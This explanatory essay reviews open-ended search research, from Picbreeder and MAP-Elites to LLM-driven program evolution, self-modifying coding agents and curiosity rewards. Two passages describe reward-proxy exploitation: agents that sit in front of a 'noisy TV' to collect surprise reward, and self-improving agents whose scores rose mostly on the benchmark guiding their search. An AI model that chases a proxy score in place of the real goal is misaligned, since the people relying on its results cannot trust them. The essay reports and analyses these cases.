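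In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether a network's internal structure matters for later learning. They repeatedly trained networks towards a variation of a pattern and back again, using only part of the input, and checked what happened to the rest. The well-organized networks forgot substantially less, provided the variation suited their structure. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, and Lehman and Stanley wired others by hand. A training objective that copied the internal structure of a well-organized network into a new one also reduced forgetting. Search without a goal is therefore one of several sources of good structure. The skull's objective was flawed because it scored only the output and not how the network produced it.

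### The argument of the book

Stanley and Lehman's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) moves from these pictures to schools, careers and the funding of science. The argument has five steps:

1. Picbreeder's users found nearly all of its best images while not looking for them.
2. This was possible because the stepping stones did not resemble the images they led to. A search that kept only the closest matches would have thrown them away.
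3. Natural evolution, technology and science work in the same way.
4. Ambitious objectives are therefore usually deceptive, although modest ones, a short step from what already exists, often work.
5. People and institutions that want great discoveries should therefore follow what is interesting instead of measuring progress towards an ambitious goal.

The standard historical example is the computer. ENIAC, completed in the 1940s, contained over 18,000 vacuum tubes, which engineers had first used to detect radio signals. In *The Trap of the Objective* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Jim O'Shaughnessy, Stanley imagines telling brilliant scientists in about 1850 to stop work on vacuum tubes and build a computer. He says the world would have ended up with neither. Another example is human intelligence. Our ancestors included something like a flatworm, whose symmetrical body was a stepping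 stone to intelligence, but a breeder selecting for intelligence would have had no reason to keep it.

### Counting the failures

The evidence for unplanned discovery on Picbreeder comes from pictures that people liked enough to publish. Secretan and colleagues' statistics leave out abandoned sessions, and most visitors showed little interest in breeding anything. The skull's history is complete, but it shows only how one successful picture was bred.

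The users also had an easier task than the automated runs. Each run had to produce one image that the researchers had chosen in advance, whereas a user succeeded by finding anything that somebody liked. Picbreeder could therefore keep producing successes even if most searches failed. Woolley and Stanley anticipate part of this objection. They grant that NEAT found the skull only once, and reply that Picbreeder's real achievement is its steady supply of interesting images. That is a good defence of Picbreeder, but it offers little help to someone who needs a particular image.

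The historical record has the same gap, since we remember the vacuum tube's part in computing only because computers followed. In an interview with Farnam Street, Stanley says that some explorations will fail and that society must tolerate this so that stepping stones can multiply. How much failure is worth tolerating depends on how often exploration succeeds.

### Users with aims of their own

Stanley's own discovery on the site convinced him that objectives were a problem. He had started from another user's picture of an alien face, hoping to breed more aliens. As he tells it in his slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, the eyes moved down the face and became the wheels of a car. He would never have picked the alien if he had wanted a car, and he concluded that he could only find one by not looking for it.

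In the interview with O'Shaughnessy, he adds that once he noticed the wheels, he steered the picture towards a car. So he started out wanting more aliens and dropped that aim for a better one. Secretan and colleagues likewise say that some users set out to breed a particular thing, such as an insect, but could change direction when something surprising appeared. This kind of search has many short-lived objectives, rather than one fixed objective or none at all.

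The users' tastes mattered too. Ten people, about 2% of the registered users, published more than half of the top-rated images. Top-rated images also had more top-rated children, 0.37 on average against 0.09 for all images, so building on what people already liked helped. But most top-rated images came from parents that were not top-rated, and a site that kept only top-rated images would have lost those lineages.

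Stanley told O'Shaughnessy that people draw on their whole experience when they judge what is interesting, so he does not think that following one's interests means acting at random. If he is right, Picbreeder shows what experienced judgement can do where a fixed formula fails, and its success may not carry over to a search without such judges. Researchers can test whether vision-language models could replace them.

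### Pictures, theories and machines

Picbreeder users can judge 15 pictures at a glance, as soon as the network generates them. A scientific theory may take years to test and, unlike a picture, can be false, however attractive it is. Applying lessons from Picbreeder to science funding therefore requires evidence from science itself.

*Review Essay* (2026), a largely favourable review by the blogger kingcnut, gives the example of Copernicus. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year. Nobody observed this shift until 1838, long after astronomers had accepted the theory for other reasons. An evaluator who required that observation would have rejected the theory. This is a strong reason not to judge new ideas by a single measure, but it does not show that scientists should work without aims, since the astronomers who developed the theory were trying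 to explain how the planets move.

The vacuum tube has a similar weakness as an example. The engineers who used it for radio were trying to solve a practical problem, turning a rapidly alternating current into a signal they could detect. Later, the builders of ENIAC set out to make a computing machine and used a component that already existed. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 130*, the host points out that people have also built computing machines from gears and from electromechanical relays. Stanley replies that those routes would be counterintuitive as well. He may be right that the parts of a great invention usually come from people working on something else, but somebody has to put the parts together, so it can still make sense to aim at the invention.

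A misleading measure can still guide a search that is able to return to other routes. *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, an earlier review, calls the book fun but repetitive and some of its examples weak. A reader's comment below it suggests solving the maze with A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the smallest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. When a route hits a wall, the algorithm goes back to another on its list. It finds the shortest way out even when its estimate is the straight-line distance to the exit, the same measure that traps a hill climber. This works because a maze has few enough places to list. The space of possible images or inventions is far too large for that, so the objection weakens the maze as an illustration more than it weakens the book's claim about ambitious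 goals.

### Apollo, the genome and the one-step reply

In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and astronauts landed in July 1969. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the human genome in 15 years, and its leaders declared it complete in 2003, although some gaps remained. Both goals were ambitious by ordinary standards, and both had fixed endpoints that people could check.

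The book exempts modest goals, so one reply is that these projects lay only one step beyond what was known. Rockets existed in 1961, and biologists had been reading DNA since the 1970s. kingcnut makes this case for the Moon landing, arguing that NASA could break many of the steps down into engineering problems despite significant unknowns. Nobody could have done so in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon.

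If "one step away" comes to mean "somebody reached it", every planned success can be called modest after the event, and none can count against the thesis. Stanley comes close to this on The Jim Rutt Show, where he says that hard problems are deceptive because otherwise they would not be hard. That makes the link between ambition and deception true by definition, so it predicts nothing.

The step to the Moon was not obviously short in 1961 either. The United States had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience, and NASA did not choose its landing method until the following year. kingcnut's criterion is more useful than counting steps because specialists can apply it before the outcome is known. When someone sets a goal, they can ask whether it breaks down into problems that people know how to work on, each with its own measure of progress. Apollo would mostly have met this criterion in 1961,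 while a computer would have failed it in 1850. The thesis then becomes a testable prediction that people seldom reach a goal by aiming at it if it failed the criterion when they set it. A famous conjecture with no agreed line of attack would also fail, so the AI proofs of 2026 are a test of the thesis.

Picbreeder's own records suggest that an objective can mislead a search even when the goal is only a few steps away. A user had reached the Warp in five generations, yet all 20 automated runs missed it. Six of 20 runs missed the Simple image, which came from the first generation. A distant goal, meanwhile, may be reachable if progress along the way is measurable. Distance seems to matter less than whether the measure improves along a route to the goal.

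Supporters of planned missions also choose their examples in hindsight. The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that governments could solve problems such as dementia and climate change by copying Apollo's methods, as John Kay's *Book Review* (2021) of her *Mission Economy* explains. But Undark (2019) attributes the Moon landing to a unique combination of people, technology, politics and luck. Apollo shows that an ambitious plan can work, but not how often such plans do. The Picbreeder skull likewise doesn't show how often searching without a fixed objective succeeds.

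Most of these objections do not undermine another lesson Stanley draws, that it is in your interest for other people to follow paths you think are wrong. He needed someone else to breed the alien and the site to keep it. This supports letting people pursue different things and storing what they find, but it does not require any of them to give up their goals. Stanley would still have found his car if the person who bred the alien had been aiming for an alien all along.

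## Search methods that keep an archive of stepping stones

Picbreeder stored pictures that people had bred for many different reasons, and anyone could breed new pictures from any of them. Some automatic searches also store varied candidates and breed from them, but use a score to decide which ones to keep. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) trace these methods to one Lehman and Stanley published in 2011, and define their aim as finding the best possible candidate in every region of behaviour space. A quality-diversity search compares a candidate only with others that behave similarly. If a search instead adds a novelty score to a fitness score, it ranks all candidates against one another and so concentrates on the regions with the highest scores.

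### MAP-Elites

The simplest quality-diversity method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. It works as follows.

1. Choose a score and a few features that describe a candidate, and divide the range of each feature into intervals. The combinations of intervals form a grid of cells.
2. Generate some random candidates, test them, and put each in the cell that matches its features. If two fall in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
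3. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its occupant.
4. Test the copy and find the cell that matches its own features, which may not be its parent's cell.
5. Put the copy there if the cell is empty or the copy beats the occupant. Otherwise discard it. Return to step 3.

In the invented example below, the score is a robot's walking speed in metres per second, and the features are leg length and weight. The last four columns show the best speed in each cell.

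| Round | What happens | Short, heavy | Short, light | Long, heavy | Long, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Three random robots | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | empty |
| 1 | The short, heavy robot has a child of the same build with speed 2.8, which the search discards | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | empty |
| 2 | The long, heavy robot has a lighter child with speed 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | That child has a child of the same build with speed 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
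| 4 | The new leader has a short-legged child with speed 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 4.1 |

The long, heavy robot is the slowest at the start, and its child is only half as fast as the leader. A search that bred only from the fastest robot would have used neither. The grid keeps both because each is the fastest robot of its build, and the eventual winner descends from both.

The number of cells determines how strongly the objective affects the search. MAP-Elites with a single cell is a hill climber, while with a huge number of tiny cells it keeps almost every new behaviour, much as in novelty search. Between these extremes, selecting by the objective within a cell can still remove useful robots, since the one discarded in round 1 might have been a stepping stone. A finer grid would keep more such robots, but the search would pick each one less often. If 10,000 cells are occupied, it picks any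 particular one only once in 10,000 rounds on average.

The choice of features matters here, as it does in novelty search. Pugh and colleagues found that in sufficiently deceptive mazes, a poor choice can prevent the search from finding the best solutions. Users often want features that have little to do with success. For example, a designer may want walking robots with different numbers of legs, although varying the number of legs doesn't itself lead to better walking. To address this, Pugh and colleagues tested searching with several descriptions of behaviour at once.

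### Goal switching

In round 4, a robot bred from the long-legged cell became the best short-legged one. This is called goal switching, in which a search bred a candidate for one goal and then adopts it for another. Clune (2019) reports in *AI-GAs* that goal switching was essential for avoiding local optima in Innovation Engines, a 2015 project that evolved recognizable images of many kinds. According to Mouret and Clune, MAP-Elites found better images for each cell in that project than a separate search for each cell did. An image-recognition network scored the images, so human taste cannot explain the advantage, though it might on Picbreeder.

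POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) invents new goals as it runs. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, paired each of up to 20 simulated obstacle courses with a neural network that controlled a two-legged robot. Starting from flat ground, the program kept doing three things:

- **New courses:** it altered courses that the robots could already finish. It accepted a new course only if the robot scored between 50 and 300 on it, which excluded hopeless and trivial ones, and it gave priority to the most novel.
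- **Training:** it trained each network to score higher on its own course.
- **Transfer:** it tried each network on the other courses, and replaced a course's network whenever another did better.

On one flat course, the robot had learned to shuffle along on its knees, since nothing there required it to stand. POET copied its network to a new course with small stumps, where the robot eventually learned to stand up and jump. When POET transferred this network back to the flat course, the robot stood up there too, and after further training it scored 349. The kneeling robot reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

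Wang and colleagues then tested whether direct optimization could solve courses that POET had invented and solved. They used POET's own training method, starting from random networks, and made five attempts at each of five courses. A score of 230 counted as success, and the best attempt on each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6. Falling carried a 100-point penalty, so the robots learned to walk forward and stop in front of the first hard obstacle.

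In another test, networks trained on a series of increasingly difficult courses leading to the target. They often reached targets in the easiest of three difficulty classes, but not in the harder two. Each attempt was allowed as much training as POET had used on the target's direct ancestors, which excludes POET's training on branches that did not lead to the target. The count of the Picbreeder skull's ancestors had the same flaw. The targets were also all courses that POET had solved, so the test could not show POET failing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee solving a course chosen in advance.

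The best evidence for goal switching comes from three runs in which networks could not be transferred between goals. No network in those runs solved a course in the hardest class, while some in the full runs did. The three runs still trained networks by score and invented new courses, so the difference comes from the transfers.

### Go-Explore

An archive can also help with a single long task. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of precise moves to earn the next reward. The game was notoriously hard for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier programs struggled because they lost track of promising places and because their random exploratory moves kept them from returning to distant ones.

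Go-Explore keeps an archive of the game situations it has reached, grouping similar-looking screens into one cell. It picks a stored situation, returns to it by reloading a saved copy of the game, and only then explores with random moves. It adds new cells to the archive and replaces a stored route when it finds a shorter or higher-scoring one. Finally, a network learns from the best routes how to play when the game includes random disturbances.

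This network averaged 43,791 points, against 11,618 for the best earlier program and 4,753 for an average human. As in the maze experiments, a good description of the situation helped greatly. When the researchers defined cells by the player's room, position, level and keys instead of by the look of the screen, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. *Go-Explore* (2019), which introduced the method, had reported averages of 43,763 and 666,474 for the two kinds of cell.

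One experiment tested the archive directly by having a simulated robot arm put an object on a particular one of four shelves, with a reward only for success. A comparison program received a bonus for reaching rarely visited cells, defined as in Go-Explore, but did not return to stored situations before exploring. After 50 times as much training as Go-Explore, it had found only a fraction of the cells and had earned no reward. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves. Its advantage depended on the ability to reload any earlier moment, which is easy with a simulator or a computer program but usually impossible in a laboratory.

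### Archives of programs

FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, search over computer programs and use a language model, rather than random mutation, to change them. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop these systems share. The language model proposes programs, an evaluator scores them, and rules determine which earlier programs to develop next. The evaluator stays fixed, so the objective does not change. The rules for storing and choosing programs keep the population varied.

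One rule for maintaining variety divides the population into islands that evolve separately, as *EvoMaestro* (2026) explains. OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, also gives each island its own MAP-Elites grid. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a version whose grid has two features: the program's length and how much its code differs from that of other programs. The language model receives the parent program and three to five others from the archive. These measures are needed because language models tend to push programs towards particular structures, as *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) notes.

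FunSearch found a cap set (a collection of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions that was larger than any previously known. AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. A computer can check any proposed answer to these problems, and a slightly better answer gets a slightly better score. These conditions suit a fixed objective, so the results alone don't show how much the archives contributed.

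### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They started with one simple coding agent and let it and its descendants edit their own code for 80 rounds, while the underlying language model stayed the same. In each round, another model read the record of a parent agent's failures and suggested an improvement, and the parent then wrote a new version of itself. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code, however low its test score.

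The system chooses parents at random, in proportion to this weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of test tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has nine such children has a weight of 0.050. One that solves only 20% but has no children has a weight of 0.047, so it is almost as likely to be chosen.

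The share of tasks solved by the best agent rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 programming exercises from the Polyglot set. On the full Polyglot set, the rise was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Part of the 38.0% was probably luck, since the researchers had picked the best of many agents by their scores on those 50 exercises. The winning agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so a search that rejected every agent scoring below its parent would have ended that lineage.

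An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces part of a system to see what that part contributes. Zhang and colleagues tried three:

| Version | How it chooses the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any archived agent, by the weight above | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
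| Fixed editor | From the archive, but the original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The version without an archive keeps the latest working agent whatever its score. It therefore lacks both selection by score and a store of alternatives, so its weaker results can't be attributed to the missing archive alone. The greedy version, which builds on the best agent instead of the latest, helps to separate the two effects. On SWE-bench, this change added 16.7 percentage points, and spreading the choice across the archive added another 10.3. On Polyglot, the gains were 16 and 8 points. In these runs, selecting by score contributed more than keeping a variety of agents, though both helped.

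Those proportions are only a rough guide. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs of the other versions. Also, although each version ran for the same number of rounds, a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run with no archive or with a fixed editor cost about $10,000.

### Removing the archive

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger set of ablations in 2026, using four language models on three mathematical problems. They compared a greedy baseline, which always developed the best program so far, with 30 other set-ups, giving each the same number of attempts. Letting the search choose among several top programs instead of one produced no significant gain for any combination of model and problem. The most consistent set-up used the best program 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random from all earlier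 programs, but its advantage was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

The full OpenEvolve recipe, with islands and MAP-Elites, ranked lowest. Gupta and colleagues added MAP-Elites and began showing the model extra programs at the same time, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of MAP-Elites. Each run also had at most 1,600 attempts, which may be too few to divide among several islands.

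Scores can help to decide which lines of search to continue. Gupta and colleagues started 12 runs with different set-ups and gradually cut them to one according to their scores. The average result was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for the best of five greedy runs with the same total budget. Dropping runs early would be risky if early scores were badly misleading, but scores halfway through predicted the final ranking well for most models and problems. Some of that agreement is automatic, since a run's best score can never fall.

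Results for coding agents are just as mixed. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) compared a search that always revised the latest agent with one that could choose parents from an archive. Both used scores on ten tasks to guide the search and to pick the final agent. The archive did better in one of four comparisons, by five tasks out of 110, and worse in the other three, by one or two tasks each. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested a search that made seven new versions of an agent in each round and continued from whichever scored highest. In its only run, this method solved 91.7% of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, while the Darwin Gödel Machine averaged 86.7%.

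An archive therefore seems to matter most when the best-scoring candidate leads to a dead end, as on POET's hardest courses. When a language model can keep improving its best program, storing weaker programs may help little. Simple hill climbing that produces seven versions per round also has some variety, since one bad change does not decide what comes next.

### Removing the score

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an archive-based system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first sampled many independent programs from a language model and kept the best. The second prompted the model with a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, and had it generate more. Both used scores only to choose the final program. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 each, the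 first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so chance may have affected these counts.

Changing how a problem was set up mattered more than changing the search. On one problem, where lower values are better, all the methods reached 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all the methods reached 0.3482. None of the systems could make that change themselves.

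Agents can improve their own code without task scores. Yang and colleagues' system, SelfSearch, gives an agent the records of earlier attempts at self-modification and prompts it to improve its tools and working methods. After ten rounds, the two resulting agents had higher average success than the original agent in all six combinations of models and benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues' main system, ELITE, uses neither task scores nor an archive to guide its search. In each round, the agent identifies weaknesses in its own code, writes seven separate improvements, and combines the ones that work together. The table compares ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine treats the archive as a tree and decides at each step whether to test an existing agent or create a new one.

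| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two archive systems had used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search, and nearly all their improvement was on those tasks. This looks like Goodhart's law, with the score rising faster than general ability, but it does not always happen. With a different language model, both archive systems also improved on SWE-bench Verified, from 48.0% to 54.0%, although ELITE reached 56.7%. In Zhang and colleagues' original experiments, the best agent from the SWE-bench search scored twice as high on Polyglot as the starting agent.

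ELITE can work without a score partly because its language model contains a good deal of knowledge about what makes software work, which the random mutations in the maze experiments lacked. ELITE also rejects new versions that fail basic checks, such as whether the code runs and whether the agent can still use its tools. When Ren and colleagues removed these checks, the average across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

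## Curiosity rewards and the noisy-TV problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent is any program that acts and observes the results. It learns well when rewards come often, like the running score in a video game, and badly when they are sparse. An agent that earns a point only for leaving a maze must first get out by chance, because until then nothing it does earns more than anything else. Go-Explore deals with this by storing the places it has reached. Another approach is to add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience, such as how much an observation surprised it, and not from success at the task:

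total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The constant β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. Without the task reward, the agent explores only for the intrinsic reward.

### Five intrinsic rewards

Suppose the agent observes s, takes action a and then observes s′. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate its reward.

| Intrinsic reward | Formula | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 1/√N(s′) | N(s′) is the number of times the agent has seen s′ |
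| Prediction error | ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖² | φ turns an image into a short list of features, and f is the agent's forecast of that list |
| Random network distillation | ‖ĝ(s′) − g(s′)‖² | g is a network with fixed random connections, and ĝ is a network that learns to copy its output |
| Information gain | Σ p(w) · log₂[p(w)/q(w)] | q(w) and p(w) are the probabilities the agent gives to a possible world w before and after seeing s′ |
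| Learning progress | log P_new(s′) − log P_old(s′) | P_old and P_new are the probabilities the agent's model gives to s′ before and after learning from it |

Simple counting fails with camera images because they seldom repeat exactly. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed inferring an effective count from how much a predictor's probability for an image rises after another exposure to it (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*). In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues proposed using prediction error with learned features. They trained the features φ so that a network could use their values before and after a step to work out which action the agent had taken. These features tend to leave out things the agent cannot affect, such as leaves moving in the wind.

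Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and others introduced in 2018, trains one network to copy the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copying network is accurate only on images like those it was trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar image. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress in 1991. Like information gain, learning progress rewards an observation for improving the agent's model of the world, whereas counts, prediction error and random network distillation reward an observation just for being unfamiliar or unexpected.

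Prediction error can produce skilled behaviour even when it is the only reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents this way in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. With Pathak's features, the agents scored more points than randomly acting ones in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, each brick the ball removes makes the remaining pattern less familiar, so the agent learns to keep hitting bricks. It also learns to stay alive, because losing brings back an opening screen it can already predict.

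In some games, though, curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers place new things along the player's path to success. If so, surprise is a proxy for progress in games, much as novelty is in a closed maze, but it may work less well in environments that nobody designed.

### A coin and a corridor

An agent rewarded for surprise can collect reward forever by watching a screen of random images. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Counting how often the agent has seen each image doesn't solve it alone, because every random image is also new.

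Surprise differs from learning. Suppose an agent forecasts the flip of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best forecast is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 every time, so the squared error is always 0.25. Suppose the agent also forecasts whether a corridor leads to a door. It always does, so the right answer is 1, and the forecast gets closer to 1 with each visit.

| Visit | Corridor forecast | Corridor error | Corridor progress | Coin error | Coin progress |
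|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the forecasts then stop changing, another 1,000 visits yield a total prediction-error reward of 10 in the corridor and 250 at the coin, so the agent stays with the coin. If the reward is instead progress, measured here as the fall in error, the corridor yields 0.24 in total and then nothing, while the coin never yields any. The agent therefore has a reason to visit the corridor and then leave. An agent that did not know whether the coin was fair would receive a small progress reward at first, while it was finding out.

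Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove the general relation for an ideal learner. If surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what it saw, then

expected surprise = information gain + irreducible noise

When an agent flips a coin it knows to be fair, the expected surprise is 1 bit, all of it noise. When it first looks down a corridor that is equally likely to contain a door or a wall, the expected surprise is also 1 bit, but all of it is information. A surprise reward is therefore the same for both on the first visit. On later visits, the agent already knows what the corridor contains, so only the coin flip still earns a reward.

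### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. When the researchers added a curiosity reward, the agents typically learned to reach the goal every time.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both Pathak's features and features from a random network, though in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. The task reward also gave these agents a reason to leave the television, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with curiosity alone. The researchers had not seen this problem in their games and added the television to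 demonstrate it.

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes an agent similarly drawn to an action that fires a shot. The paper's method treats an observation as new only if it is many steps away from those in memory. The view after a shot is one step from the view before it, so firing earns no curiosity reward.

### Remedies and their limits

Pathak's features were meant to filter out noise, and they can remove noise that the agent does not influence. They fail when the agent holds the TV's remote control, because the picture depends on the agent's action, and the features that help identify the action can therefore include the picture.

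Another remedy is to train several models and reward the agent where their forecasts disagree. When they predict coin flips, the models eventually all settle on 0.5, so they agree even though every forecast is wrong. But until they have seen enough flips, their disagreement looks the same as disagreement about something learnable.

A third approach trains the model to predict both each outcome and how noisy it will be, then subtracts the expected noise from the prediction error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) found that, in a simulated grid of rooms, a noisy screen greatly reduced exploration by a prediction-error agent but hardly affected one that subtracted the noise. The method needs a reliable estimate of the noise, but early in training the agent has seen too little to distinguish noise from outcomes it hasn't yet learned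 to predict.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to rewarding learning progress. They trained one network to predict the next observation and another to predict how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward was the predicted old error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. They compared this method with the other remedies on a simulated car in a valley, measuring how many of 100 regions of position and speed the agent visited. In the noisy version, one action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

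| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Distance in steps from remembered states | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

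Learning progress lost the least, but it started well below three of the other methods. With noise, it led disagreement by six percentage points, a small margin given its standard deviation of 14.6 over five runs. The noise-subtracting agent explored little even without noise, so it may have done poorly because it didn't suit this task. The drop for Pathak's features is much too large to be due to chance.

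Hou and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. Informative data therefore always produce some reward, but a high reward does not guarantee that the agent has learned much.

Measuring learning progress also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to update its model and test it again after each observation. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a sequence model could avoid this computation by adapting its predictions to the observations in its input, without retraining. They prove that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions can equal information gain in every environment. One reason is that seeing where you are helps you predict where you will be next, even if you already know all the rules. This problem disappears when each result depends only on the experiment chosen and not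 on the state left by the previous one. In that setting, a reward they designed approaches information gain as the series of experiments grows longer. Many scientific experiments are roughly like this, so learning progress may be easier to measure in them than in navigation tasks such as mazes.

Some curiosity rewards would fail even with unlimited training. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. Play keeps the display on, and the display responds to button presses with digits and colours, following a random rule that the agent already knows. The agent learns nothing from the display, yet a surprise reward always favours play, and a count reward favours it over any run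 of at least 64 steps. A reward for empowerment, which measures how much the agent can influence what it sees, also favours play. These results are proved for the best possible strategy under each reward, so a better learning algorithm would only choose play more reliably.

Rewarding changes of belief is safer, but the measure of change matters. Suppose an agent considers yes and no equally likely, and its reward is the total change in the two probabilities. A direct answer moves one probability from 0.5 to 1 and the other from 0.5 to 0, for a reward of 1. Suppose the agent instead collects weak clues, each of which moves both probabilities by 0.25, until it is certain. After three clues its average reward is 1.25, more than for the direct answer, even though half the time it still does not know the answer. Rewarding total information gain avoids this problem. Viteri and colleagues prove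 that it always rewards better exploration if the agent considers a finite set of possible worlds, rules none of them out at the start and does not discount later rewards.

Calculating information gain exactly requires a list of possible worlds, which is rarely available in research. Information gain also doesn't measure whether the information is worth having, so an agent could earn a large reward by memorizing a telephone directory.

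### Surprise as a reward for research

AutoDiscovery, a system from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses a language model's surprise to guide research. A user supplies a dataset but no question. Language models then propose hypotheses, write and run code to test them on the data, and interpret the results. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, calculate the surprise as follows:

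1. Ask the language model n times whether the hypothesis is true, and count the k answers of "true".
2. Run the experiment, show the model the results, and ask n more times. Count the m answers of "true".
3. Describe the belief before the experiment as Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) and the belief afterwards as Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + 2n − k − m). A Beta(a, b) distribution expresses uncertainty about a probability, and its mean is a/(a + b).
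4. Calculate the information gain from the first distribution to the second. This is the Bayesian surprise.
5. Count the hypothesis as surprising only if the mean belief crosses 0.5.

Suppose the model answers "true" 6 times out of 30 before the experiment and 30 times out of 30 afterwards. Its mean belief rises from 7/32, or 0.22, to 37/62, or 0.60, which crosses 0.5, so the hypothesis counts. With only 20 "true" answers afterwards, the mean would reach 0.44 and the hypothesis would not count. The search uses only this yes-or-no result, so a belief that barely crosses 0.5 gets the same reward as a complete reversal.

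In one breast-cancer dataset, AutoDiscovery tested whether mutations in two genes, PIK3CA and TP53, occur together less often than chance would predict. Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) gives the mean belief that the hypothesis was true as 0.50 before the analysis and 0.82 after it. The initial belief favored neither answer, so "surprise" here meant settling an open question rather than overturning an expectation.

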